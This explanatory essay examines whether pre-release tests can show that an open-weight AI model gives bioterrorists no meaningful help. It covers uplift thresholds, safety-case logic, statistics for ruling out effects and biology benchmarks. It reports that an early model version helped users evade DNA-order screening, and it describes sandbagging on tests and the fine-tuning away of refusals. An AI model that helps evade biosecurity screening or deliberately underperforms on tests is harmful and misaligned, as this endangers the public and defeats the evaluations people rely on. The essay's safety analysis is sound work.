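# Whether tests before release can show that an open-weight AI model gives no meaningful help to bioterrorists

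## What a developer would have to show, and why public weights make it harder

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Chinese developers such as Moonshot have all released models this way. A developer cannot recall a file that strangers have already copied, so it has to settle questions about misuse before publication. One of the gravest is whether the model would materially help someone trying to carry out a biological attack. Developers run tests to find out, but how much those tests can prove depends a good deal on exactly what the developer claims.

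### Open and closed release

A model's weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers adjusted during training. They store whatever the model has learned, whether about contract law or virology. Fine-tuning is further training, usually far shorter than the original, on examples chosen to give a finished model a new skill or manner. Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, but that refusal is also stored in the weights, so a person who can change them can fine-tune it away.

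A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users send it text and get text back. The company can require user accounts, record who asked for what, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that read the traffic and block dangerous exchanges. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let customers take home, while others control every interaction with it.

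Keeping weights private has drawbacks too. Open models tend to be cheaper, and users can adapt them without depending on a supplier. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the guardrails on leading closed models treated the work as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers in a July 2026 letter not to prohibit open weights, while conceding that such models carry "real and distinct risks". Never publishing weights would avoid the biological question, but many people think it would sacrifice too many of the benefits of open models.

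### The path of an attack, and who might take it

To carry out a biological attack, an attacker has to plan it, obtain materials, do laboratory work, produce enough of the agent in a usable form, and release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which models need special safeguards, similarly divides the creation of a biological threat into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, also describes a similar sequence, in which a model's answers are only "one small step" in a long process.

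That is less comforting than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has an even chance of getting through each of four stages but only a 1 per cent chance of managing the laboratory work. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 1 in 1,600. If a model makes success at the planning stage certain and does nothing else, the chance doubles, to 1 in 800. If it leaves planning alone and raises the odds in the laboratory from 1 to 10 per cent, the chance becomes 1 in 160. So help with one step can matter even when the other steps stay hard, and it matters most at the step where people usually fail. If some stage remains truly impassable, on the other hand, help elsewhere achieves nothing. (Real attackers may try again or buy in what they cannot make, and a good plan may ease the later stages, so nobody should take the multiplication too literally.)

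*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a research review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), concludes that uplift, the increase in a person's ability from using AI, exists but mainly affects digital tasks. Physical work still depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can seldom write down. But some physical steps can now be outsourced or automated. Commercial suppliers make physical DNA to order from a digital sequence, so the review treats their screening of orders as a natural checkpoint. It also describes laboratory tests in which a language model wrote scripts that correctly directed a robot to assemble DNA. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* likewise calls access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, though not an absolute one.

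The amount of help also depends on who receives it. Novices don't know enough to ask good questions or notice wrong answers, and according to Chan and colleagues, people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do. An expert in a neighbouring field may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge, while a specialist mostly gains speed and breadth. Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment, so they can act on information in ways a lone attacker cannot. Insiders at a laboratory already have access and can get around controls meant for outsiders. States are already so capable that their relative gain is probably small, but according to the review, even a modest improvement may matter more in their hands. A test on novices is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would help a group with two trained biologists, and it could overestimate or underestimate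 that help.

### What "meaningful help" means

A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. This is a convenient definition to start from because it specifies several points that looser language leaves open.

"Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could have done without the model. OpenAI sets that baseline at unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, which include search engines and scientific papers but predate the wide use of capable chatbots. A model that merely repeats what a diligent person would have found in a library gives no counterfactual help, even if its answers look alarming. But a model can give a great deal of counterfactual help without containing any secret information, if it saves a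 person from mistakes that would have stopped him.

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is narrower than the word suggests. An experiment on volunteers with no scientific training could therefore find no effect even if the model would help the novices OpenAI describes.

"Known" threats are those that already exist. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers new ones. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole production of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. Read literally, the two definitions omit a competent biologist who wants to make a known agent and would succeed more often or more quickly with a model's help, since that person is neither a novice nor pursuing anything novel. Perhaps OpenAI assumes that such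 a person needs no help. That may often be true of a lone specialist, but it is much less obvious for a group whose members each know part of the work.

The framework doesn't define "meaningful" with a number. It links the High threshold to a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks by non-state actors, and it counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or when economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. But it leaves to judgement how large an increase in one person's chance of success would count. OpenAI sets scores on automated tests in advance as warning signs, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence. This may be a sensible way to run a company, but an outsider who wants to check the claim of "no meaningful help" must first decide how much help would have been too much.

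The wording may change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Any replacement will still have to specify who receives the help, compared with what, for which task and how much.

### Two different claims

A developer can claim "no meaningful uplift" against two different baselines, and the two claims are easy to confuse. The absolute claim is that a model gives no meaningful uplift over resources that include no AI model. OpenAI's High threshold, which uses a 2021 baseline, concerns this claim. The marginal claim is that a model adds no meaningful uplift over the models people can already get.

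A developer can be right about the marginal claim and wrong about the absolute one. If existing models already give novices serious help, a new model of equal ability adds almost nothing to what an attacker can do, but it is still dangerous by the standard of 2021. The marginal claim also gets easier to make as other developers publish stronger models, while the absolute claim does not. A long series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, can therefore greatly increase what an attacker can do even if every developer's marginal claim was true.

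OpenAI used both comparisons for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, which its researchers fine-tuned for harm in tests before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that they gave the marginal comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer has no meaningful way to intervene once the weights are out. That fact could also support requiring the stricter claim, since a mistake would be permanent. The case for the marginal view is that withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally capable one. This is a reasonable argument about the effect of one developer's decision, but it does not establish that the model is harmless.

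The *Preparedness Framework* allows the marginal argument only under certain conditions. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and says publicly what it is doing. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It is hard to see how an open-weight release would meet that last condition when compared with another open-weight release, since users can strip the safeguards from both.

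### What a closed release allows

The developer of a closed model can also concede that the model is dangerous and rely on safeguards to keep users from its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when its *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat that product as High in biology and activate the corresponding protections. It did so again with GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model of November 2026, which it released to the public even though it had determined that the model meets the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. That determination is in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the model's release, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

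SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, had tested those safeguards in the preceding weeks. It received access on 26 October and published its account in December as the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Its testers worked with several versions of one underlying model. Some had every safeguard that the public product would have. Another lacked the external biology classifiers, so only the model's own trained refusals could block an answer. A "railfree" version, which OpenAI never released, had neither kind of biological safeguard.

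The versions without working safeguards were very capable. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, the version without classifiers correctly answered about 61 per cent of the questions it did not refuse, while the human experts scored 21.6 per cent. On another benchmark, which measured whether the model could help a user get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, the railfree version scored 69.8 per cent, slightly below the 72.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

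Earlier models had refused every request on the screening benchmark even with the classifiers switched off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent. In some cases it replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio points out that a user could then apply that help to the hazardous sequence. The testers delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers still off, the corrected model refused every request on the benchmark. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the release followed four days later.

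The public was less exposed than these numbers suggest, because every version with full production safeguards blocked the task throughout. The failure was in the model's refusals, a second line of defence that matters because users might trick the classifiers or OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers. A perfect score on one benchmark does not prove that the repaired refusals would hold against a patient adversary. Still, the closed release worked roughly as it should. Outsiders found a weakness, and OpenAI fixed it while it still controlled the model, without having to remove any of the model's knowledge of biology.

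### What publishing the weights gives up

The *Preparedness Framework* lists three kinds of claim that a developer can make about safeguards against malicious users: the model refuses and resists attempts to get around its refusals, monitors catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights undermines all three. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, and Guerra, whose team at RAND examined open-weight models, says that removing the safeguards from those models was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Monitoring requires requests to pass through a server, but people can run downloaded weights on their own hardware. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict access.

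A developer that releases its model's weights also gives up smaller powers. Anthropic, which develops the closed model Claude, banned and reported accounts that had misused it in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News. The developer of an open model has no account to ban when someone runs the model on their own machine, and will probably never hear of the misuse. It can attach a classifier to its own hosted copy, but people who download the weights can run the model without it. It can also publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. If OpenAI had released the weights of the early GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's discovery would have come too late for the copies already made. The refusals would have been a poor defence even after repair, so the railfree version's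 scores would have been the ones to worry about.

Closed models can also be tampered with, as Guerra acknowledges, and a determined user will sometimes get past every filter, but the developer can notice and respond. Without that chance, the developer of an open model has to rely almost entirely on showing that the model lacks the ability to help, and the evidence for this has to be complete on the day of release.

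The evidence must first cover the model as an attacker could alter it. Wallace and colleagues criticize the usual practice of reporting how often an open model refuses unsafe requests, because it examines only the version that the developer released. OpenAI's framework accordingly calls for tests on a version that hardly ever refuses, and for the tests to include fine-tuning if the company intends to publish the weights.

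It must also cover the range of people who might use the altered model. A result for novices does not carry over to trained biologists or organised groups. Chan and colleagues ask evaluators to report uplift separately for each kind of user and level of expertise.

No ethical experiment can follow an attack from the first plan to the release of the agent, and Guerra concedes that the end-to-end risk is "really hard to test". Developers therefore test safer tasks that stand in for parts of the attack, and have to argue that nothing important happens between those parts.

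Finally, the evidence has to hold for years, because the weights will still be available when people find better ways to use them. Software that lets a model make plans and use other tools can make it much more capable than the model alone, and someone may write that software long after the developer has finished testing. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and promises to reassess as techniques improve. If a reassessment of a closed model is worrying, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can also retest it, but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

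## The logic and statistics of proving that help is absent

Suppose a developer gives a model to ten volunteers, withholds it from ten others, and finds that the two groups do about equally well at a laboratory task. The developer can truthfully report that it found no statistically significant uplift, but this result is consistent both with a model that is useless for the task and with one that helps a good deal, because twenty people may be too few to detect the difference. To claim that help is absent, the developer also needs an argument connecting the test to the risk of bioterrorism, and enough data to exclude any increase in success that would matter.

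### The inability argument

Companies in nuclear energy, aviation and other hazardous industries write safety cases: structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The kind that suits an open-weight model is the inability argument. As Clymer and colleagues (2024) put it in *Safety Cases*, the claim is that the system is too weak to be dangerous even if its developer published it and removed every restriction. In outline:

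- The harm requires the model to supply some ability, X.
- A test, T, would reveal X if the model had it.
- The testers brought out the model's full strength.
- The model failed T.

If all four statements are true, the model cannot enable the harm, but testers observe only the failure directly and have to argue for the other three. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out such an argument for cyberattacks, and most of it carries over to biology. They start from a risk model, which specifies a kind of attacker, a method and a target. From that they derive proxy tasks, safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, and test the model on those. They also list "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail.

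A test may measure an ability that attackers don't need. For example, testers might check whether a model can write a complete laboratory protocol, when the attackers they worry about can already find protocols and get stuck working out why an experiment failed. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest routes to harm, since a model too weak for those is unlikely to manage harder ones. That is sensible, but testers can misjudge which route is easiest for a model, because how hard a task is for people is often a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Governments may also keep some methods of attack secret, so a list based on public sources would miss them.

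T may also be a poor test of X. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest checking a proxy by seeing how well it predicts performance on similar harmless tasks. In their example, a proxy passes if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in results. That would be a good result in much of behavioural science, but it could leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can ethically check whether a proxy that works for the harmless tasks also works for the dangerous one. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer eager to release a model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly.

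The claim that a model was tested at full strength has already failed in practice. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A safety case based on the original score would have wrongly concluded that the model could exploit few of these flaws, even though the score itself was accurate.

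A model may fail a test even though it has the ability being tested. A grader can mark a good answer wrong, or the model can recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to check the results. If a model still fails after fine-tuning on examples of success, they treat that as evidence against sandbagging, though they accept that this method can miss abilities if the examples are poor.

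Their template treats each claim as simply true or false, and they suggest that later versions attach probabilities. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent confident of each of the four statements, and its doubts about them are unrelated. Its confidence that all four hold is then only 66 per cent. (The model may be harmless even if one of the statements is false, so this is not the probability that it is safe. It is how far the argument can be trusted to show it.)

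### Why a failed test sets no upper limit

Success on a test gives a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that correctly diagnoses a failed experiment, for example, can do at least that much. A claim of no meaningful help needs an upper bound, a level that the model will not exceed whatever people do with it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current tests cannot supply one. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether a better prompt, more training or better software would have turned a failure into a success. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) also treats a developer's own measurement as a lower bound, and concludes that before publishing a model's weights, developers must test how much ability others could draw out of it.

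Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could, in principle, assess misuse of an existing model. Attackers can use only the abilities they manage to bring out, so testers need only be better than attackers at bringing them out. The developer of a closed model has some advantage, because its staff can work with versions that don't refuse and can fine-tune for the dangerous task. Publishing the weights gives attackers the same options and puts them on "essentially the same footing" as the testers.

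This may overstate what a lone novice could do, who will probably have less money, expertise and computing power than a large developer. Goemans and colleagues use modest effort to represent unsophisticated attackers and the best known methods to represent the most capable. A developer could reasonably claim that no novice working today will get much more out of the model than its own specialists did. That claim would be much harder to defend for a well-funded group five years from now. A developer can also leave room for error by setting its limit well below the level it considers dangerous, although a jump from 5 to 71 per cent suggests the gap may need to be very large.

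A test that finds nothing alarming is still some evidence that a model is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from the research arm of the security company APIsec, shows how to weigh that evidence. The calculation depends on how often the procedure finds something alarming in a dangerous model and how often it does so in an acceptable one. If these rates are 90 and 10 per cent, finding nothing divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If they are 90 and 85 per cent, finding nothing divides the odds by only 1.5, because the procedure flags most acceptable models too.

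To estimate the detection rate, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the ability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them. In biology it may be hard to find a control that everyone accepts, since nobody has shown by direct experiment which models would enable an attack. Still, a test that regularly misses help that an older model is known to give is poor evidence about a new one.

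Inability arguments are also likely to stop working as models become more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) predicts that models will cross dangerous capability thresholds, after which developers will have to argue that something prevents people from misusing those capabilities. Developers of open-weight models can rarely make that argument.

### When nobody succeeds

Even if the test is good and the testers have brought out everything the model can do, chance can still mislead them. Suppose *n* people attempt a task with the model's help, each with the same unknown probability *p* of success, and one person's result doesn't affect another's. The probability that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is small when *p* is large, so if they all fail, that is evidence against large values of *p*.

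To get a bound at 95 per cent confidence, set that probability equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all *n* attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is the rate above which *n* straight failures would occur less than one time in twenty. When *n* is reasonably large, this bound is close to 3/*n*. Kaur traces this approximation, called the rule of three, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

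With ten people and no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. With 76 people, roughly the size of each group in the laboratory trial run by the non-profit Active Site, it could be as high as 3.9 per cent. Lowering this upper bound to 1 per cent takes about 299 people, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 2,995. The true rate may be zero in each case, but the experiment can't distinguish zero from the other values below its bound.

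The bound also limits uplift, since a model cannot add more to people's success rate than the rate they achieve with it. But it holds only for people and tasks like those in the test, and only if the trials are independent. Thirty attempts by each of ten people do not count as 300 independent trials, and a hundred questions from one expert, each based on the last answer, count as a single trial. Kaur makes the same point about prompts. If testers write them in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is only about 29 per cent of the number of prompts. So 299 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to roughly 3.4 per cent.

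### Ruling out an increase

Usually some people succeed without the model, so testers have to compare a group that has it with a group that doesn't. In a conventional trial, they assume that both groups have the same success rate and reject that assumption only if the data are surprising enough. A small trial seldom produces data that surprising. If a non-significant result counted as proof of safety, developers would have an incentive to run the smallest trial that would be accepted.

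*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that weak statistics can hide a real effect, but it also sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. The stricter level protects against reporting an effect that doesn't exist. In a safety trial, missing a real effect is the more serious mistake, so Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to reverse their usual priorities and guard more against missed effects than false ones. They propose that researchers who find no significant difference test whether the effect falls within limits set in advance.

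Medical researchers use non-inferiority testing to show that a new treatment is not appreciably worse than an old one, and the same method suits the claim that a model gives no meaningful help. Testers first choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in success that they will treat as negligible. They assume that the model raises success by at least that much, and they reject this assumption only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin. A small trial has a wide interval, so it will usually fail to support the claim of safety.

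For an example, take a task at which 6.6 per cent of people succeed without the model, close to the rate in Active Site's internet-only group, and suppose the researchers want to rule out a doubling. The margin is then another 6.6 percentage points. They accept a 5 per cent risk of clearing a model whose effect is as large as the margin (a one-sided test at 5 per cent), and want an 80 per cent chance of clearing a model that truly has no effect (80 per cent power). The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

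(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the success rate, 0.066, and *d* is the margin, also 0.066. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. The result is about 175 people per group, or 350 in all. Other margins give very different sample sizes under the same assumptions.

| Increase to rule out | Success rate with the model at that limit | People per group |
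|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16.6% | about 77 |
| 6.6 points (a doubling) | 13.2% | about 175 |
| 3.3 points | 9.9% | about 700 |
| 1 point | 7.6% | about 7,600 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed, so a trial that can exclude a large effect may be far too small to exclude a modest one. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume the model has no effect. If it raises success by two points, ruling out a doubling takes about 410 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95 per cent power, which takes about 306 people per group even if the model has no effect. Yet their example of the smallest effect worth worrying about is a fivefold increase, and a trial designed to detect that could easily miss a doubling.

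Non-inferiority tests are easier to run when the subjects are not people. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) plans one comparing how well two AI models judge recorded interactions, which needs about 500 interactions in each field it covers. Biological trials, by contrast, may occupy each participant for weeks. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) acknowledges that evaluators may have to limit their samples for practical reasons. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) expect most such studies to be too small for adequate statistical power, and they would combine the numbers with qualitative observations. Observing where volunteers go wrong can suggest whether a better model would have helped them avoid those mistakes, but it doesn't make the statistical estimate more precise.

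Large trials also take time. Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, proposes in an essay for the evaluation organisation METR that researchers run trials perhaps twice a year, separately from the release of any one model. He limits this proposal to releases that a developer can meaningfully reverse, so an open-weight developer would need the result before publication.

### How small an increase can matter

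The statistics can't tell anyone which margin to choose. That depends on how much harm an increase would do, which a simple formula can approximate:

expected added harm = number of attempts × change in the probability of success × damage from a success

The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1 per cent chance of success without the model and 1.5 per cent with it, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model therefore adds 20 × 0.005 × 10,000, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. A trial with 175 people in each group would see, on average, about two successes without the model and two or three with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To rule out an increase of half a percentage point, researchers would need about 4,900 people per group.

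If only one person attempts an attack every ten years, the same increase adds five expected deaths a year. The number of attempts and the damage therefore matter as much as the change in ability, but tests of the model don't measure either of them.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, tries to estimate all of them for attacks by individuals or very small groups who might start an epidemic. In one scenario, AI lets an additional 10 per cent of people with STEM bachelor's degrees synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The estimated annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6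 per cent.

Righetti's 90 per cent range for annual deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000, so the estimate is too uncertain to set an exact margin. But it does suggest that a 10-point margin is too generous. If a tenth of the increase did a tenth of the harm (a crude assumption), a one-point rise would still mean about 1,200 expected deaths a year. Ruling out a one-point rise in the earlier example would take about 7,600 people per group.

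Righetti's model also assumes that AI help would double the rate at which people without doctorates in laboratory biology try to make a virus, whereas the simple formula holds the number of attempts constant. Trials can't measure such an increase, because the researchers assign the task to every participant.

A developer could fairly object that the same reasoning could be used against publishing a biology textbook, since even a tiny probability multiplied by a large enough disaster gives a large expected harm. Open models have benefits, and Goemans and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to a separate judgement that takes benefits into account. A developer may therefore decide that the benefits justify a one-point increase, but that decision needs a different defence from the claim that there is no increase.

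### Whether several barriers add up

A developer might also reply that weak evidence about each stage can together support a strong conclusion, because an attacker has to get through every stage. If the evidence limits the chance of success to 10 per cent at each of four stages, the chance of completing the attack is at most one in 10,000.

This works if the stages are independent, so that someone who passes one is no more likely to pass the next. If the same 10 per cent of people pass every stage, the chance of completing the attack is still 10 per cent. The real chance is presumably somewhere in between, because patience, money and technical skill help at more than one stage. An organised group can also find a different person for each stage.

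*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points to a result about testing machines. If a machine fails only when all its components fail, and those failures may be related in any way, testing the components separately gives no better assurance than testing the whole machine. An attack has the same structure, with a completed stage in place of a failed component. Suppose that 75 people attempt each of four stages, 300 people in total, and that none succeeds. The chance of completing all four stages can't be greater than the chance of completing any one of them, so the 300 failures are about as informative as 300 failures at the entire attack, and they give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the chance of completing it. The bound for each stage alone is 3.9 per cent, and if the stages are independent, the four bounds multiply to less than one in 400,000. The difference comes entirely from assuming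 independence, which tests of separate stages cannot check because they never follow one person from one stage to the next.

Errors in the evidence also have to be independent. If testers fail to bring out the model's full ability at the planning stage, they have probably failed at the laboratory stage for the same reason, and a better fine-tuning method could then overturn all four results at once.

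Small amounts of help also multiply. If people succeed half the time at each of four independent stages, and a model raises each rate to 60 per cent (again, invented numbers), the chance of passing all four rises from about 6 to 13 per cent. But a trial would need about 300 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at any one stage. A developer could run four smaller trials, find no significant effect in any of them, and publish a model that doubles the overall success rate.

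The reply is much stronger when a developer can show that one stage remains almost impassable with or without the model. It could then concentrate its testing on that stage, but it would need good evidence about the stage for every kind of attacker it claims to cover.

### A threshold for declaring uplift

In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights published detailed criteria for deciding whether a model gives uplift with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) specifies in advance who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack the study covers and what size of improvement matters.

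They tried the framework on a pre-release model with 527 non-experts, who wrote attack plans. In biology, participants had completed at least one relevant college-level course but not a degree in the field. One group of 45 planned without the model and then revised their plans with it, another 45 never had it, and 49 had it from the start. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which ones had been written with the model's help.

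The researchers declare "material uplift" only if at least one of these scores improves both when people write a plan with the model and when they use it to revise an existing plan. Each improvement must equal at least 10 per cent of the scoring range and be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after a Bonferroni correction, a stricter threshold that allows for the many comparisons. Further criteria cover the quality of the model's instructions and whether the plans seem likely enough to work. In biology, experts judged that 19 per cent of the sampled material reached expert level, but the researchers found no material uplift. Only the radiological plans met all the criteria.

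Fixing the criteria beforehand is an improvement because it stops a developer from deciding, after seeing the results, that an effect was too small to matter. But the framework tests for the presence of uplift, and researchers conclude "no material uplift" when the evidence for it falls short. Every extra condition for finding uplift makes it easier to reach that conclusion by mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks.

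The 10 per cent rule can also miss a large relative change. Technical experts estimated that the biological plans written with the model from the start had, on average, a 7 per cent chance of delivering a weapon. If the plans written without it had averaged 1 per cent (an invented figure), the model would have raised the chance sevenfold, but the rise of six percentage points would still have been four short of the threshold.

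One of the biological findings would have been different if the framework had used the other expert panel's estimate. Gupta and colleagues compare the plans with historical plots and set a threshold of 4 per cent for the likelihood of mass casualties. Technical experts put the average likelihood at 2.6 per cent, while experts in terrorist operations put it at 19.6 per cent. The framework uses the lower figure, which is defensible because a plan that fails technically fails altogether. Both figures are expert opinions about written plans that nobody carried out.

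Gupta and colleagues could use the same data to test properly for absence, by treating 10 per cent of the range as a non-inferiority margin and checking whether the confidence interval for each increase lies below it. Scores carry more information per person than a pass or fail, so the groups might be large enough. If scores on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20 (another invented figure), comparing the 49 people who began with the model to the 90 who began without it would rule out a 10-point increase whenever the observed increase was below about four points. That would be a stronger result than "not significant", though it would apply only to written plans by people with little training.

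In response to the radiological finding, Amazon added training against the harmful uses and updated its content moderation. In repeat tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. But people who had the weights could undo the training and run the model without the moderation, so the earlier result would be the better guide to the risk of an open-weight release.

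## Benchmarks of biological knowledge and skill

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with agreed answers, provide the cheapest evidence about a model. A program sends each question to the model, compares the reply with the answer key and reports the percentage the model got right. Testers usually run the whole set more than once because a model can answer the same question differently each time. They can also run it on a dozen other models under the same conditions.

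Biological benchmarks are well suited to supporting the argument that a model is unable to give bioterrorists meaningful help. Anyone trying to produce a virus has to grow cells, handle DNA and work out why an experiment failed, and a model that can't answer questions about these tasks can't help much with them. A developer whose model does badly on the benchmarks could therefore stop testing early.

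### The question tests

Several developers use benchmarks written by SecureBio, the non-profit that tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to SecureBio, the original version has 322 questions on practical virology, focused on troubleshooting experiments, and some require the model to interpret images. The questions cover methods that people could misuse, but SecureBio left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

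Two text-only tests follow the same design. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on laboratory work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 on methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs.

All three tests use exact-match scoring, in which the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. This makes guessing nearly useless, since a list of four statements allows 15 selections and a list of ten allows 1,023. It also makes scores look low. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets a seven-statement question entirely right only 48 per cent of the time. On the same assumptions, scores of 31 and 61 per cent correspond to judging about 85 and 93 per cent of statements correctly,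 so a model with twice an expert's score doesn't know twice as much.

World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions on advanced research problems, and the model has to write out its answers. Graders check each answer against a rubric listing what it must contain and which errors it must avoid. SecureBio intends the questions to require knowledge that only a few specialists have.

### ABC-Bench

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running programs or searching the web. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on three tasks that form part of one route to obtaining a hazardous piece of DNA. The agent is asked to divide a sequence into fragments that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join, to get a sequence past the screening that suppliers run on orders, and to write instructions for a laboratory robot that joins DNA fragments.

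The researchers gave partial credit for each requirement an answer met. They also paid biologists to try the tasks without AI, allowing up to five hours for each. Results from 9 to 13 biologists counted for each task, and their average scores on the three tasks were 33, 22 and 20 per cent. Each of the eight models beat the median biologist on every task where it gave enough answers to score, although three refused the screening task altogether.

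Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, with a harmless commercial kit. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the instructions for three experiments, all of which assembled the DNA correctly. A person passed the robot software's error messages back to the model, which then corrected its mistakes. The model succeeded more often than in the simulated version, where it didn't always check its own work. A benchmark score can therefore underestimate what a model achieves for someone who reports errors back to it.

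### Thirteen open-weight models

In November 2026, the developer Reflection compared Beam, its first open-weight model, with 12 others, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from three runs of each test.

| Test | Questions used | Human reference | Beam | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | Beam, 61% |
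| Virology Capabilities Test, updated version, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |

All 13 models beat the human reference on the pathogen test, with scores from 48.3 to 61 per cent. They all beat it on the molecular biology test too, where the lowest score was 43.2 per cent. Beam's first place on the pathogen test means little, because five models scored between 60 and 61 per cent. If the 100 questions are a sample of all those that experts might have written, a score near 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way. (Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than that, because they all answered the same questions.)

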